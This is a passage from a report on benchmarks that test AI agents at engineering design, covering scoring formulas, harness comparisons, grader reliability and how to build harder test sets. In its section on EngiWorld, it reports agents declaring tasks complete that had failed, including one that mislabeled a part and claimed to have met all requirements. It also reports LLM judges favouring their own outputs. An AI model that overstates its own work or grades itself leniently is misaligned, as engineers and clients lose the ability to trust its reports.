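| Accuracy from sensors on a car body (higher is better) | 0.9617 | 0.9628 | 0.9632 (three models) |

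GLM-5's encryption program was 6% faster than the starting one, while GPT-5.4's was five times as fast as GLM-5's. GLM-5's truss was a large improvement but still 18% heavier than Claude's. The scheduling task is the most informative of the four because its optimum is known. GLM-5's score of 88.5 means that its schedules took about 13% longer than the best possible ones. Without such a reference, even the best design from the nine models might be far from good. Beating a baseline shows that a model can find some improvement, but calling the result good requires comparing it with a known optimum, an expert's design or a specification a customer would accept.

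Average rank, the benchmark's main measure, has a similar weakness, because a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. GPT-5.4 had the best average rank and the top score in 24 tasks, but it made no improvement in seven others, including all three structural ones. Its position was also unstable. Its average rank was 5.68 in the original run, which put it in the lower part of the table, and 3.54 in a complete rerun under the same protocol, which put it first.

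Chi and colleagues also tested whether it is better to keep revising or to start again. With 256 steps in total on ten tasks, one long run by gpt-oss-120b gave the best results, and 16 separate runs of 16 steps reached 91% of that level. This supports the view that feedback, not only extra chances, helped the models in EngDesign. But in runs of 500 steps, most improvements came in the first 30 or so steps, and they tended to get smaller as the run went on.

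### Models that run but behave wrongly

A design can run in a simulator without errors and still be wrong. This risk is especially clear in Modelica, a language for describing physical systems with equations. A sign error in a model of a heated tank may make heat flow from the cold side to the hot side, and the simulation may still finish normally.

Wang (2026), in *Beyond Executable Models*, built a benchmark of 232 Modelica tasks around this problem. An agent repairs a faulty model, writes a new one from an engineering brief, or tunes the parameters of an existing one. It has 15 minutes and can run simulations, but it can't see the official tests. A submission x for task t passes only if it clears every applicable check:

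PASS(t, x) = I ∧ M ∧ C ∧ S ∧ B

The symbol ∧ means "and". I stands for the required interface, M for limits on the model's structure or parameters, C for Modelica's own model check, S for a completed simulation and B for the required behavior. Repair tasks have no separate behavior check.

Wang ran each task once with two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each worked in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and Wang's own Pufibara. Pufibara keeps a list of the requirements and links every simulation result to the version of the model that produced it.

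| Tasks passed | Sonnet 5, Pufibara | Sonnet 5, Claude Code | DeepSeek, Pufibara | DeepSeek, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair (132) | 131 | 125 | 130 | 124 |
| New model (50) | 32 | 26 | 35 | 27 |
| Tuning (50) | 39 | 36 | 37 | 34 |
| Total (232) | 202 | 187 | 202 | 185 |

Pufibara scores 87% overall with either model, but much of that comes from the repair tasks. On the 100 tasks that check behavior, it passed 71 with Sonnet 5 and 72 with DeepSeek, while Claude Code passed 62 and 61. Pufibara led in every category, but its own developer ran the comparison and ran each task only once, so the evidence that it is the better harness is limited.

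On the hard tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 5 submitted 21 new models that ran but behaved wrongly, and Pufibara submitted four. A grader that checked only whether a model ran, and not how it behaved, would have passed at least 47 of Claude Code's 50 new models instead of 26.

Wang tested the grading programs for new models and tuning with valid answers, which had to pass, and with answers that ran but were wrong, which had to fail. Even so, Wang warns that "finite scenarios cannot establish universal physical correctness". For example, a pressure controller that handles a sudden increase in load may still fail when the load drops, and a test that includes only the increase won't reveal that failure. A pass means the model met the stated requirements in the tested scenarios.

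### Design results beside knowledge scores

Several of these models have also taken tests in which every question has one right answer:

| Model | Questions with one right answer | Design tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% (AMSBench, undergraduate) | 22.6% (EngDesign) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% (AMSBench, undergraduate) | 29.5% (EngDesign) |
| GPT-4o | 88% (AMSBench, undergraduate) | 15.7% (EngDesign) |
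| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% (EngTrace) | 52% or 64% (new Modelica models, depending on the harness) |

The first three models are within 2 points of each other on the circuit questions, but Gemini's pass rate on the design tasks is nearly twice GPT-4o's. Similarly, GPT-5.4 answered almost all of its EngTrace problems correctly but couldn't improve a truss, a tower or a beam in Frontier-Eng. The subjects differ, so the exact gaps mean little, but a high score on questions doesn't guarantee a high rate of working designs.

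Part of the gap comes from all-or-nothing grading. An EngDesign task has 4.7 graded items on average, so a model with an independent 80% chance of satisfying each one would pass only about 35% of the tasks. Partial credit removes most of this effect. With it, GPT-4o averaged 37 points out of 100, Claude 41 and Gemini 48, still far below the scores on the circuit questions.

The working conditions explain another part, since the models in EngDesign's main experiment had to submit a design without simulating it, which few engineers would do. But Sonnet 5 could run simulations in the Modelica tasks and still failed at least a third of the new models. Knowledge matters in both kinds of test, since gaps in it were among the most common causes of failure in EngDesign. A design task also requires the model to choose which knowledge applies and satisfy several requirements at once.

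### What simulation leaves out

Simulation can check only what someone has turned into a number or a rule. In practice, some requirements are never written into the specification. For example, a client may assume without saying so that an electrician can replace the pump house cable without digging up the yard, and an experienced engineer would ask about it. Benchmark makers deliberately remove such gaps. Guo and colleagues used a language model to look for missing information in each prompt and had the contributor supply it, while Chi and colleagues accepted only tasks with a complete specification. This makes grading fair, but the model never has to identify requirements the client left out.

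Cost appears in some tasks, such as those on managing stock in a warehouse, but many leave it out. For the data center, Frontier-Eng averages the following score over four scenarios, with a minimum of zero in each:

score = 100 · √(0.85c + 0.15w) − 5d − 0.5u

Here c and w are the fractions by which the policy reduces carbon emissions and water use, d is the number of computing jobs it drops, and u is the number that finish late. Cutting carbon by 10% and water by 4% with no dropped or late jobs scores about 30, close to the best published result. The formula leaves out electricity prices and battery wear. It also fixes how much a dropped job matters compared with a ton of carbon, a tradeoff that an engineer would have to discuss with the owner.

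A design that works in the simulator may also be hard to build. In one Frontier-Eng task, the model makes a beam stiffer by choosing the density of the material in each small element. A computer can easily calculate the stiffness of such a beam, but a workshop may have no practical way to make it. The tower task is more realistic in this respect because the model must choose from a fixed list of steel sections, though neither task tests whether a crew could reach the bolts.

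Finally, project documents often disagree. The client's brief for the pump house might allow a voltage drop of 5% while the wiring rules allow only 3%, and an old drawing might show a duct that the contractor never installed. A simulator needs one limit and one duct size, so someone has to settle these conflicts before the test begins. Wang, for example, reviews each hidden test to make sure it doesn't contradict the brief. A test of whether a model notices such conflicts would have to leave them in and provide the project files instead of a single consistent prompt.

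## Whole engineering assignments given to AI agents

Some newer tests give an agent the whole project folder, including outdated drawings and contradictory documents, and ask for the files an engineer would hand over. Google researchers released one of these tests, *Physical-Engineering's Last Exam* (*PLE*), in October 2026. It has 85 assignments: 30 mechanical, 27 electrical, 18 civil and 10 structural (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). An assignment comes with 61 files on average and 207 at most, such as PDFs, spreadsheets, emails and 3D models. One electrical assignment is a much larger version of the pump house problem. The agent has to choose the switchboards, cable trays and cables for 32 circuits and keep every cable within its current and voltage-drop limits.

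The agent can open and edit files and run code for up to six hours, without internet access. It sees neither the grading criteria nor a score while it works, so it has to decide for itself when the work is good enough. In EngDesign, by contrast, the models that revised their designs got a grading log after each round.

### Two ways of writing an assignment

Practicing engineers recruited by Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data to AI developers, wrote 44 of the tasks from start to finish. Each task reads like a request from a colleague or client. In one, a cost estimate has to go to a broker who arranges bonds, which guarantee that a contractor will finish the job. The agent must check one section of the estimate against a report on water levels in the pipes and three drainage sheets from a nine-sheet set of plans. It then corrects the quantities and prices, works out the new bond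 figure and writes a memo for an engineer to sign.

A rubric of about 21 yes-or-no items determines the score for such a task. In the bond task, the correct subtotal of $1,303,717.70 has a weight of 10, while a presentation detail typically has a weight of 1. Claude Opus 5.5 checks the finished files against each item.

Engineers and language models wrote the other 41 tasks together. An engineer submits a brief describing the situation, goal and constraints. Claude Opus 5 then collects real documents that the team may legally reuse, builds the project folder, and writes a grading program and a reference design. A second copy of Opus 5 attempts the task three times without seeing the grader. If its average score is above a set limit, the first copy analyzes what made the task easy and makes the task harder. Engineers recruited by Mercor then check the task and make it harder still where they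 can.

In one of these co-authored tasks, the agent receives a 3D model of a hall with 128 equipment cabinets on the floor and nothing overhead. It must route cable trays, chilled-water pipes, fire sprinklers and busways (enclosed metal bars that carry large currents) below the ceiling. The plans show the layout, the schedules list the sizes, and a section drawing gives the heights. Where the sheets disagree, the agent must decide which to follow. Every row of cabinets and every cooling unit needs a connection, the sprinklers and electrical equipment need clear space around them, and the routes should be as short as practical. A program measures the routes and checks the finished 3D model for collisions, and a single serious collision or unconnected row reduces the score to zero.

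### Credit for meeting constraints and for quality

A rubric of yes-or-no items can't distinguish a good design from a barely acceptable one. Han and colleagues give the example of two wire schedules that both meet the electrical code, although one costs over 20% more to install. For 37 of the 41 co-authored tasks, they therefore use a formula that also rewards quality:

s = 0.4p + 0.6 · G · O′

Here p is the share of a task's roughly 30 constraints that the design meets. G is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. O′ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the design is than a naive one that meets the constraints but has not been optimized. The other four tasks, two like the equipment hall and two on laying out a site, have their own scoring rules.

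When the goal is the cheapest design, the calculation of O′ starts from

O = c_bound / c

where c is the cost of the agent's design and c_bound is a proven lower limit on the cost of any design that meets the constraints. The next step compares O with the naive design's value:

O′ = (O − O_naive) / (1 − O_naive)

A negative result counts as 0. Suppose the cables for a building can't cost less than $90,000, and the naive selection costs $112,500. Then O_naive is 0.8. An agent whose cables cost $100,000 has an O of 0.9 and an O′ of 0.5, because 0.9 is halfway between the naive design's 0.8 and the limit of 1. If its design meets 91% of the constraints, including all the hard ones, it scores 0.364 + 0.300 = 0.664. If the unmet 9% include a hard constraint, such as a cable too thin for its current, G is 0 and the score is 0.364.

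The formula gives the naive design a low score, 0.400, even if it meets every constraint. That is just 3.6 points more than the design with the overloaded cable, which a reviewing engineer would send back while approving the naive one. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether a design is safe, and the share of designs that meet every hard constraint is more informative.

### Designs that miss a hard constraint

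Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code had the best average, 50.6% over all 85 tasks. On the co-authored tasks, the items it delivered met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the items met every hard constraint. The rest had at least one fault that made them unsafe or unworkable.

As in EngDesign, all-or-nothing grading turns a few misses into many failures. If an agent has an independent 91% chance of meeting each hard constraint, a design with nine of them passes only 43% of the time. The failures therefore don't mean that the agent is especially careless about safety. An engineering office still has to find the faults, and that may mean checking the whole design, because the finished files don't indicate which requirements the agent missed.

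Meeting 91% of the constraints gives about 36 points out of 100, and this configuration averaged 48 on the co-authored tasks. If the four tasks with their own rules are roughly typical, only about 12 points came from quality. The designs that met every hard constraint would then be, on average, almost halfway between the naive design and the limit, so the agent's workable designs seem to have been reasonably economical.

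*PhysDesignBench* (2026) shows a similar gap between partial and full success on 26 tasks in which agents design physical devices with engineering software. The highest average score was 0.474 out of 1, but no agent met the engineering requirements in more than 5 tasks.

Weaker agents often failed completely. Han and colleagues tested 14 models in up to seven harnesses each, for 86 combinations, and 23% of the runs scored zero. The agent delivered nothing to grade in a quarter of the zero-scoring runs, and in most of the others it delivered files that earned no credit. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored zero in only 11 of its 255 runs, so most of its lost points came from designs that were partly right.

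That configuration scored 69.9% on civil engineering tasks, 50.7% on electrical, 46.6% on structural and 40.5% on mechanical. The origin of the tasks may explain some of the differences, since all ten structural tasks are co-authored, and co-authored tasks had lower scores than expert-written ones in every harness.

### Similar knowledge scores, different results on assignments

Scores depended far more on the model than on the harness. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 47.3% and 50.6% across the seven harnesses. With each model in its best harness, scores ranged from 0.7% to 50.6%.

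A multiple-choice test would not have predicted that range. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page lists the highest MMLU-Pro scores the company has measured, and four of those models also took Google's test:

| Model | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | Physical-Engineering's Last Exam (best harness) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.0% | 42.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 48.3% |
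| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 14.2% |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro are 0.2 points apart on the multiple-choice questions and 34 points apart on the assignments. A lack of engineering knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason for Gemini's lower score on the assignments. MMLU-Pro contains little engineering, but Gemini also scored 92.5% on ThermoQA's free-form thermodynamics questions. It is probably worse than GPT-6 Astra at working for an hour with dozens of files. Llama 4 Maverick is a more extreme case, having answered 85% of the recall questions in *QuArch* correctly but never scored above 0.7% on the assignments.

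The engineering assignments are hard for reasons besides their length. Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% on Mercor's test of banking, law and consulting tasks, which also take several hours and require several programs, but at best 43.2% on the engineering assignments. Stricter grading could explain some of the gap, but an engineering design also has to obey physical laws and building codes that don't apply to a consultant's report.

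### How precise the scores are

Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scores 48.3% on Mercor's leaderboard, compared with 50.6% in the paper. Both scores cover all 85 tasks, so a different selection of tasks can't explain the gap. Neither the paper nor the leaderboard page gives a reason. Chance variation between runs could explain part of it, but all five configurations on the leaderboard score lower there than in the paper, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. This suggests that the grading or the version of the tasks also differed. The two sets of figures shouldn't be mixed in one comparison, and they are easy to confuse because GPT-6 Astra's score in the paper is also 48.3%.

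Han and colleagues ran every task three times in each configuration. Average scores were fairly stable across runs. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, for example, averaged 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6%. Scores on individual tasks varied much more. With this model, the best and worst of three attempts at the same task in the same harness differed by 15 points on average, and by 30 points or more in over a sixth of cases. A company that tries an agent once on one past project could easily get a misleading result.

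Rerunning the same tasks also can't show how the agent would do on different ones. With 85 tasks and an average near 50%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of tasks could be as much as 11 points, though partial credit makes it smaller. For the ten structural tasks, it could be about 31 points. Comparisons between models are more precise because all of them attempted the same tasks, but a 2-point lead, such as Claude Opus 5.5's over GPT-6 Astra, is still weak evidence that one model is better at engineering.

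Since Claude Opus 5.5 judged the rubric items for every model, including itself, Han and colleagues tested how much the judge mattered. They graded 1,159 of its runs again with three judges:

| Second judge | Same verdict on an item | Change in score on those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 again | 98.7% | none |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | +3.3 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.5% | +1.3 points |

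Claude Code remained the best harness under every judge. The judges showed some sign of favoring their own answers. On the expert-written tasks in Claude Code, replacing the Claude judge with Gemini raised Gemini's score by 3.6 points and Claude's by 1.3. A bias of about 2 points doesn't change the overall results, but it is as large as the difference between the two leading models. The check compares language models only with one another, so it can't reveal mistakes that they all make but a licensed engineer would catch.

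Claude Opus 5.5 cost $17.18 per task in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra cost $9.15 in Codex, OpenAI's harness. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $2.55 and scored 28.2%. The eight most expensive configurations, at $27 to $54 per task, all scored below Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code took an average of 97 minutes on a co-authored task and 31 minutes on an expert-written one.

### Hard by selection, and made by vendors

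The team that built the test kept the co-authored tasks only after a leading model had failed to do well on them. As with other filtered tests, a score of 48% on those tasks does not estimate how an agent would do on a random sample of engineering work. The selection may also have been unfair to Claude Opus 5, since the team adjusted the difficulty until that model did badly.

However, selection probably isn't the main reason scores are low. The experts wrote the other 44 tasks without this procedure, and Claude Opus 5.5 still averaged only 49% to 53% on them, depending on the harness. The two groups are graded differently, so the comparison is rough, but if selection had created most of the difficulty, the gap between their scores would probably be wider.

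The companies involved also have commercial interests. Google sells some of the models in the test, although its best one came fourth. Mercor sells training tasks written by the same network of experts, and a benchmark on which every model struggles is good advertising for those tasks. Independent repetition would help with both concerns. Han and colleagues plan to publish 29 of the tasks and keep 56 private to limit contamination. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes running six open models on the test using the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

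### Agents that operate engineering software

Engineers do much of their work in specialized programs, but agents in Google's test could mostly avoid these by writing code. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 26 such programs. Its 1,301 tasks involve designing parts, simulating them, preparing instructions for machine tools, modeling buildings, designing circuit boards and making 3D graphics. The agent types commands or writes scripts in 691 of the tasks, and works from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard in the other 610.

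A checking program reopens the files that the agent saved and measures properties such as dimensions, electrical connections and simulation results. For most tasks, the agent gets 1 point if the files meet every criterion and 0 otherwise. In some tasks, the agent must improve a design, for example by making a part lighter. The design must meet every constraint before it can score between 0 and 1 for quality. This is stricter than Google's formula, under which a design that breaks a hard constraint can still score up to 0.4. The overall score is the average task score multiplied by 100.

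To limit the cost, Gao and colleagues ran seven models on a sample of 306 tasks. These are the results, with the tasks that require several programs also shown separately:

| Model | All tasks | Commands and scripts | Mouse and keyboard | Several programs | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.7 | 48.6 | 40.5 | 8.3 | $18.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 47.9 | 28.6 | 4.2 | $9.57 |
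| Qwen3.8 Max | 26.3 | 35.3 | 16.6 | 0 | $6.44 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.1 | 37.2 | 14.2 | 0 | $2.08 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.9 | 48.3 | 2.0 | 8.3 | $0.80 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.3 | 31.3 | 16.7 | 0 | $5.85 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 31.5 | 1.0 | 4.2 | $0.44 |

Every model scored zero on 129 of the 306 tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which led on EngTrace's calculation problems, nearly matched Claude Opus 5 on tasks where it could type commands, but it completed only three tasks with the mouse and keyboard. A company that wants to use it would need engineering software that accepts scripts.

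The low mouse-and-keyboard scores are partly due to the limit on turns. Most of these tasks allowed 200 turns, and in each turn the agent looked at the screen once and took its next actions. Reaching the limit accounted for 55% of the failures. Some agents might have finished with more turns, though at a higher cost.

Tasks that required several programs were by far the hardest, and only 6 of 168 attempts succeeded. To separate this difficulty from that of the programs themselves, Gao and colleagues compared each model's scores with its scores on single-program tasks that used the same software and interface. The models kept 68% of their single-program score when working from a drawing, 64% when optimizing a design, 30% when choosing suitable software, and only 11% when passing work between programs.

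In one failed attempt, a drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it into the next program. In another, a table of circuit board dimensions had the wrong column heading, so the next stage couldn't use it. An engineer who noticed either mistake could correct it in a minute, but the agents continued with unusable data.

Gao and colleagues also gave agents a freer version of four of these tasks, in which they could use any software in any order and only the final design counted. All 28 attempts at the original versions had failed, but 13 of 28 attempts at the freer version succeeded. Gao and colleagues conclude that the handoffs are the main obstacle, but the freer version was also easier in other ways, because it had no checks on the intermediate files and always let the agent use commands. Even so, the models could often reach the engineering goal. A correct final design may be enough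 for some projects, but not for one where a colleague needs the intermediate model in a particular program.

Most failures by the two strongest models came from stopping too early. GPT-5.6 Sol had declared the task complete in 87% of its failures, and Claude Opus 5 in 74%. One agent cut a channel into a part from the wrong side. Another mislabeled a mounting hole on a circuit board and then reported that it had met all the requirements. In the analog design trials, GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake by editing a working amplifier until it failed. In both cases the agent misjudged the state of its own design, an error that questions with an answer key don't test for.

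Letting agents look at pictures of their work did not reliably improve their scores. On command-line tasks without a drawing, an image-viewing tool raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 33.3 to 36.6 but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 48.1 to 41.5. A picture can show that a hole exists, but the agent has to measure the hole to confirm its depth.

### Freelance projects and an employer's own standards

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a broader test made up of real paid freelance projects. It measures how often evaluators judge an agent's result to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

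In the same Anthropic results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the two best models on Google's engineering assignments, both score about 21% on freelance projects. Google's test of 14 models did not include Fable 5.2, so the best public model might already be able to score above 50.6%. However, freelance projects cover many kinds of work, and a model's rank in one test is a weak guide to its rank in the other. The older Claude Fable 5 scored only 34.9% on the engineering assignments, well behind Opus 5.5.

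For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

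Epoch AI's tasks are research and analysis rather than engineering design, and they reflect what one employer wants. But the 17-point gap suggests that an employer can learn something from testing models on its own work that public benchmarks don't show. Epoch AI also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about tests in which a language model grades open-ended work, including the half of Google's assignments that rely on a rubric.

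Even the most realistic of these tests end when the agent delivers its files. Nobody builds the design, and no client changes the budget after seeing the first drawings. The agent bears no liability, so a licensed engineer still has to check the work before signing it. Han and colleagues measured what the agents cost to run, but not how long this review would take. When more than half the designs break a hard constraint, the engineer's hours could easily cost more than the $17 spent on the agent.

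## How to extend a textbook question set toward industrial tasks

Few companies could afford to build a test like Google's, but a company that already has a textbook question set can extend it toward real work in steps. Each step should add only one new demand, so that a drop in the score has a clear cause.

### Start with decisions, not chapters

The first step is to list the decisions that engineers in the field make. For the pump house, these include what current to design for, which cable to install, whether the duct is large enough, and which of two conflicting drawings to follow. A few experienced engineers can compile the list from recent projects, noting how often each decision comes up and what happens if it is wrong.

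Han and colleagues collected ideas for their assignments with a six-field form: the situation, the files an engineer would start with, the goal, the constraints, a way to check the result, and the format of the finished files. The checking field is especially useful because it shows early which tasks nobody could grade. *LED-BENCH* (2026), a test of reading large engineering drawings, also began with a practical need. People with engineering backgrounds specified what a complete answer must contain and, after language models had helped draft the questions, checked each one against its drawing.

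The next step is to sort the decisions by topic, task type and difficulty. The largest engineering example is *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026), which combines 55 topics from nine fields with seven task types (definition, explanation, calculation, comparison, design, troubleshooting and "code") and three levels, making 1,155 cells. GPT-5 Mini wrote 50 questions with reference answers for each cell, or 57,750 in all.

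Seven models answered about a tenth of the questions in their own words, and three other models scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average scores were 4.48 for GPT-5, 4.31 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.96 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Every model did best on definitions and worst on design. The gap between the two was about 0.55 points for the strongest models and more than 0.93 for the smaller ones, a weakness that a single average would not show.

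ERI also shows two ways such a plan can go wrong. Models did better on the "professional" questions than on the "graduate" ones, probably because the level was set only by an instruction to GPT-5 Mini. ERI's list of task types also describes "code" as guidance on codes and standards, while its marking checklist describes it as writing a computer program. A company should therefore define each task type with an example and set the levels by testing the questions on engineers.

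The reference answers are a more serious problem, because no engineer has checked them systematically. Naser and colleagues estimate that at most 1.7% are badly wrong, based on how rarely the strongest models got low scores. But this method can't detect errors that those models share with GPT-5 Mini. If GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini misunderstand a rule in the same way, their answers will agree and GPT-5 will score high. Naser and colleagues plan to have people check a subset. They warn that the questions are tidier than real problems, that some answers may rely on outdated standards, and that no ERI score is evidence of compliance or safety.

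ERI gives every cell the same number of questions. A company should instead put more questions where decisions are frequent or mistakes are expensive. A plan for low-voltage distribution might begin like this:

| Decision | Task type | Level | Short questions | Larger tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the voltage drop acceptable? | Calculation | New graduate | 60 | 0 |
| Which cable should we install? | Design | Two years' experience | 40 | 10 |
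| Why does the breaker trip when the pump starts? | Troubleshooting | Five years' experience | 30 | 5 |
| Which of two conflicting drawings is right? | Document checking | Five years' experience | 10 | 15 |

### The cable question in six forms

The cable question can grow from a textbook exercise into a small project. The costs below are rough estimates for an engineer who knows the subject:

| Form | What it newly tests | Grading | Cost to make |
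|---|---|---|---|
| With options | Recognizing the result | A program reads the letter | About an hour, mostly for distractors and review |
| Without options | Producing the result | A program accepts numbers within 2% | A few minutes more |
| Changed numbers | Applying the method reliably | The same program recalculates the answer | Half a day for a template, then almost nothing |
| Manufacturer's table | Finding and adjusting the data | A program checks the result and the values used | One or two hours per table |
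| Smallest cable | Choosing a design within limits | A program checks both limits, then the size | One or two days |
| Full schedule | Finding inputs and resolving conflicts | A program checks each circuit, and a rubric covers the notes | Several days to weeks |

Once the question specifies a line-to-line drop and a lagging current, the correct option is 5.5 V. Without options, a 2% tolerance accepts any answer from 5.36 to 5.58 V. That range excludes the 5.0 V that results from forgetting the reactance, but includes the 5.54 V that results from ignoring both the reactance and the power factor, so removing the options doesn't prevent the second mistake from being marked correct.

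Changing the numbers can expose the shortcut. At 130 A, 60 m and a power factor of 0.8, the correct voltage drop is 4.97 V, while the shortcut gives 5.40 V, 9% too high. Some changes won't expose it, because with this cable the shortcut falls within 2% of the correct answer at any power factor above about 0.89. The program that generates the numbers should therefore also calculate the result of each known mistake and discard any set of numbers for which a mistake would still be marked correct.

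The next version gives the cable's size and attaches the manufacturer's table instead of stating R and X. Suppose the table lists 0.387 ohm/km for a 50 mm² copper conductor at 20 °C, but the cable runs at 70 °C. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% of its 20 °C value per degree, so its resistance at 70 °C is 0.463 ohm/km. With the same load and reactance as before, the voltage drop is 5.7 V. A solver who copies the table value gets 4.8 V, a mistake that a textbook question can't reveal if it states R.

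In the fifth version, the solver has to choose the smallest cable that can carry 130 A and lose no more than 5 V. The current ratings here are typical values for one way of installing the cable:

| Conductor | Current rating | Drop at 70 °C | Drop with the 20 °C resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 mm² | 119 A | 7.4 V | 6.3 V |
| 50 mm² | 144 A | 5.7 V | 4.8 V |
| 70 mm² | 184 A | 4.1 V | 3.5 V |
| 95 mm² | 223 A | 3.1 V | 2.7 V |

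The answer is 70 mm². A solver who checks only the current or forgets the temperature chooses 50 mm². The 95 mm² cable is safe but unnecessarily expensive, so it could earn partial credit, while a cable that breaks either limit should earn none. With only four sizes in the table, the task is close to a multiple-choice question again. To pass, the solver should therefore also have to give the voltage drop and choose correctly for several different loads.

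The full schedule covers a few dozen circuits, like the 32 in Google's cable-sizing assignment, and the inputs are in the project files. One drawing might show a 60 m route to the pump house and a later revision an 85 m route. The equipment list might give a larger motor than the wiring diagram. The files should settle some of these conflicts, for example through a register of current revisions. For the others, the model should point out the conflict and state an assumption.

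*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical way to create such conflicts. Experts change a single detail in real construction drawings, such as a label or a reference to another sheet. On 16 tasks of finding conflicts between drawings and specifications, four models averaged 26 to 55 points out of 100. They averaged 50 to 72 when software from the researchers' company had first converted the drawings into structured data, so part of the difficulty was finding the right information.

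The models always found a wrong label when a search of the text could reveal it, but they averaged 5 points when they had to follow a line on the drawing to see what the label pointed to. On another task, checking suppliers' documents against the project's requirements, models often reported problems that didn't exist, and no average exceeded 23.1. A fair test therefore needs errors in the drawings as well as in the text, some files without errors, and a penalty for false alarms.

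The full schedule adds several demands at once, so a failure is hard to explain. *Buildrix* (2026), a test built from real building projects, addresses this problem by keeping three versions of each task: the original request, which is often unclear; a clarified request; and the clarified request with expert advice. If a model succeeds only when the request is clarified, its main difficulty is working out what the client wants. The company can also give the model the correct lengths and loads for all the circuits. If the model then chooses the right cables, its difficulty is reading the files.

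### Checking the grader

A program that compares a voltage with a limit needs little checking beyond a few worked cases. A person or a language model has to grade the notes on conflicting drawings, and the company should find out how reliable that grading is.

It can start by having two engineers mark the same work independently. Suppose they each accept or reject 100 notes:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
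|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| A rejects | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

They agree on 86 notes. Cohen's κ corrects this for luck with the same formula as Scott's π, except that it uses each marker's own acceptance rate. The agreement expected by chance is 0.78 · 0.76 + 0.22 · 0.24 = 0.646, so

κ = (0.86 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.60

The two engineers should discuss the 14 disagreements, settle a final verdict on each, and rewrite any criterion that caused several of them.

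*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure on a large scale. Two groups of people marked 2,458 rubric items for research reports and programming work, and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a κ of 0.81. The work took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item. At that rate, a schedule with 25 rubric items would take about five hours.

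The company can then compare the automatic grader's decisions with the final verdicts. Suppose 76 of the 100 notes are acceptable and 24 are faulty, and the grader accepts 75 of the acceptable notes and 9 of the faulty ones. It is right 90% of the time, which looks better than the agreement between the engineers, but it accepts more than a third of the faulty notes. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on acceptable and unacceptable work. For this grader it is (98.7% + 62.5%)/2, or 81%.

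In their tests, the best models reached 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on programming, about as good as a single human grader. But different models did best on the two kinds of work, and neither kind is engineering, so a company should test a grader on its own tasks.

Rubric items should be yes-or-no questions wherever possible. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that models answer such questions well but are weaker at awarding partial credit. ERI's five-point scale has a similar weakness, since its strictest judge gave scores 0.70 points lower on average than its most lenient one. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-5 and the much smaller Mistral 7B.

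Reversing a criterion is a way to check the grader that takes little engineering time. If the grader accepts a schedule because "every circuit loses less than 5 V", it should reject the same schedule when the criterion becomes "at least one circuit loses 5 V or more". In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which used medical conversations, the judge correctly changed its verdict in only 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's.

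The most important check on a grader is to test it on deliberately flawed designs. An engineer takes a correct schedule and introduces one fault at a time, such as an undersized cable, a missing circuit or a length from an outdated drawing. The flawed versions should look as professional as the original. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that models grading students' mathematics were too generous when a wrong solution looked plausible, sometimes even after they had identified the main error. The test should also include unusual designs that work, such as two smaller cables in parallel, because a grader may reject anything that differs from the reference.

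The number of flawed designs determines how much a perfect result proves. If a grader catches all n of them, the company can be 95% confident that it catches at least this share of similar faults:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 10 designs this is 74%. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) applies the same formula to repeated runs of an agent and calculates that showing 90% reliability takes 29 successes in a row, and showing 99% takes 299.

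### Checking the test against engineers and the job

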